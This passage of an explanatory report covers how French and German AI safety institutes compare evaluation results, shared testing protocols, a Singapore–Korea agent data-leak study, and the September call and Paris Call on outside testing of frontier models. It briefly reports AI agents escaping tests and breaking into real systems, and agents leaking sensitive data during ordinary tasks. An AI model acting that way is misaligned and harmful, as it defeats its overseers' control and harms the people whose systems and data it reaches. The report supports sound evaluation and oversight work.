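| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| INESIA: 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| DE-AISI: 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |

The intervals overlap widely, but overlap is not a strict test. If the model's true success rate were 65% in both cities, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large (three or more successes) in about 24% of such pairs of tests. The institutes therefore have no good evidence of a real difference, though they have not ruled one out.

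Each institute would need about 40 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 50%. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Britain's hardest network cost $168, so 40 runs would cost each institute about $6,700. That is cheap for a government, but the median run took 15 hours, so an institute would have to run all 40 in parallel to finish within a day or so. An institute with a few days of access before a release might not manage this.

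More runs reduce only random error. If the two institutes set different token budgets, even a thousand runs each will precisely measure two different things. DE-AISI should therefore first run the French test unchanged on the same version of the model. If the results agree within the margin of error, it can then write its own prompts and check whether the finding still holds. If it starts with its own prompts and gets a different result, the cause will be unclear.

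### What a shared protocol would fix

In February 2026 the network's members published their points of agreement on automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and the questions they had not settled. CAISI called the consensus "preliminary". Fuller guidance followed in July.

According to NAAIMES, evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and the same graders, and should check a grading model against human judgement on a sample of answers. Identical prompts simplify comparison, but a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators looking for a model's best performance may therefore adapt the prompts, as long as they record what they changed and why. They should adjust the prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, since otherwise they may have fitted the prompt to the test.

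The guidance also asks evaluators to record:

- the exact version of the model and of the test code
- the company whose servers ran the model, because two hosts can offer the same model with noticeably different abilities
- whether the safeguards were on
- the number of attempts and the uncertainty of the result
- complete logs, including those of the grading model

With such a record, DE-AISI could find out in an afternoon that it had tested a model with its safeguards on and INESIA with them off, which the two could otherwise argue about for weeks. The record would not guarantee identical results, because a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero.

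The NAAIMES guidance leaves out the areas that worry governments most: agents, attempts to get around safeguards, and how a model tends to behave. NAAIMES says, however, that much of the advice also applies to agents. INESIA's road tunnel test and Britain's tests on simulated company networks both evaluate agents. The members plan to work on agents next.

UK AISI lists some of the questions left open in February, including whether an evaluation should start from an account of how a capability could lead to real harm, what evaluators should measure first when money and time are short, and how much they should publish. By July three members had answered one question each, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole products instead of models on their own. Canada argued for publishing as much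 as possible while withholding material such as test questions on biological weapons and methods for getting around safeguards.

INESIA took the question about scarce resources. It advises evaluators to decide first whose decision a test should inform and which result would change it, and to run quick tests before deep ones. (The paper appeared under INESIA's own name in July, so Boursorama was wrong to call the December publication INESIA's first.) The advice would suit DE-AISI well. If BSI only needs to know whether to warn hospitals about a model, two successful attacks may be enough, and spending another month to find out whether attacks succeed 50% or 80% of the time would be a waste.

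### A test by two institutes

Singapore and South Korea have already run the kind of two-country test that France and Germany might run. During the third exercise, evaluators noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then tested this problem together (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The agents had to complete everyday office and customer-service tasks in several steps without leaking data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) appeared on 19 January, six months after the Vancouver meeting.

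Both institutes had just completed the same large exercise, with common tasks, software and instructions for judging results. INESIA and DE-AISI lack that shared experience, but French evaluators know the network's methods first-hand, and much of the material is public. A data-leak test on a model already on sale would also avoid most of the problems with confidential access, so it would be a sensible first project for INESIA and DE-AISI.

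### The September call for mandatory testing

In autumn 2026, heads of government themselves took up the outside testing of AI models. On 21 September, around the UN General Assembly in New York, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for control of the most advanced models. The call followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real systems.

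The signatories want mandatory testing of models before release, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also want qualified outside experts to assess the models, with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when a model passes an agreed threshold.

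Chancellor Merz signed for Germany and Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. France did not sign, and neither did Britain, Japan, India, the United States or China. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible in such a European group, but said that not signing is different from opposing the idea. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister responsible for AI, had not commented when the article appeared.

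The call goes further on outside experts than the AI Act, which lets providers evaluate their own models before release. Germany and the Commission have therefore endorsed a stricter rule than the one now in force. But the call has no legal effect, and the countries where most leading developers are based did not sign it.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France presented its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Macron hosted about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November, and governments and companies signed the text. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

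The list was still open, and by the next morning the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. Germany and the Commission are on neither list. The wording also varies slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

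| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Not listed on 9 or 10 November |
| European Commission | Signed | Not listed on 9 or 10 November |
| AI companies | Not among the signatories | Ten on the first list |
| Testing before release | Should be mandatory | No specific requirement |
| Outside evaluators | Should have sufficient access to judge the risks | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
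| New international structures | Consider a body to set standards and check compliance | Explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help |

Four months after agreeing to work together on AI safety, France and Germany had each signed a major declaration on the subject without the other. Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Canada signed both, so the texts are compatible. Neither government has publicly explained why it did not sign the declaration the other signed, and the reason may be diplomatic rather than technical. France did sign a text that credits the September call with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

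For evaluators, the most useful promise in the Paris Call is to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for tests and results. The signatories also want common technical standards, and they name the international network as a body that can make results comparable. France has promised to publish findings and Germany has not, so INESIA has a political reason to publish that DE-AISI lacks. If the two run a joint test, they will still have to agree on publication.

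### Whether the Paris Call has teeth

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, the French organisation that had pressed the Commission to enforce the AI Act, considers the Paris Call too weak. Stanciuc adds that the companies did not agree on any shared risk limits. Without a limit, a developer can test a model, find that it is very good at attacking power grids, and release it without breaking its commitments under the Call.

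The wording supports CeSIA's position. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders three days with a new model can reasonably say that three days is its existing practice. There are no deadlines or penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories keep their promises.

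The signatories would answer that they had to start with something companies would sign. They write that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone, and the developers control the models. Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security" and said that the participants had backed independent public assessments of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026). The companies did make specific promises to disclose their models' known risks and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use, where lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies.

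This is a fair defence of the Paris Call as a first step, but not of its clause on outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting Britain's institute test models before release, so the clause changes little for them. It might have had the most effect on companies that did not join, including Google and Meta. An evaluator at INESIA can now remind OpenAI of its promise when asking for early access to a model, but if OpenAI replies that access would not be appropriate, the Paris Call gives the evaluator no further way to press for it.
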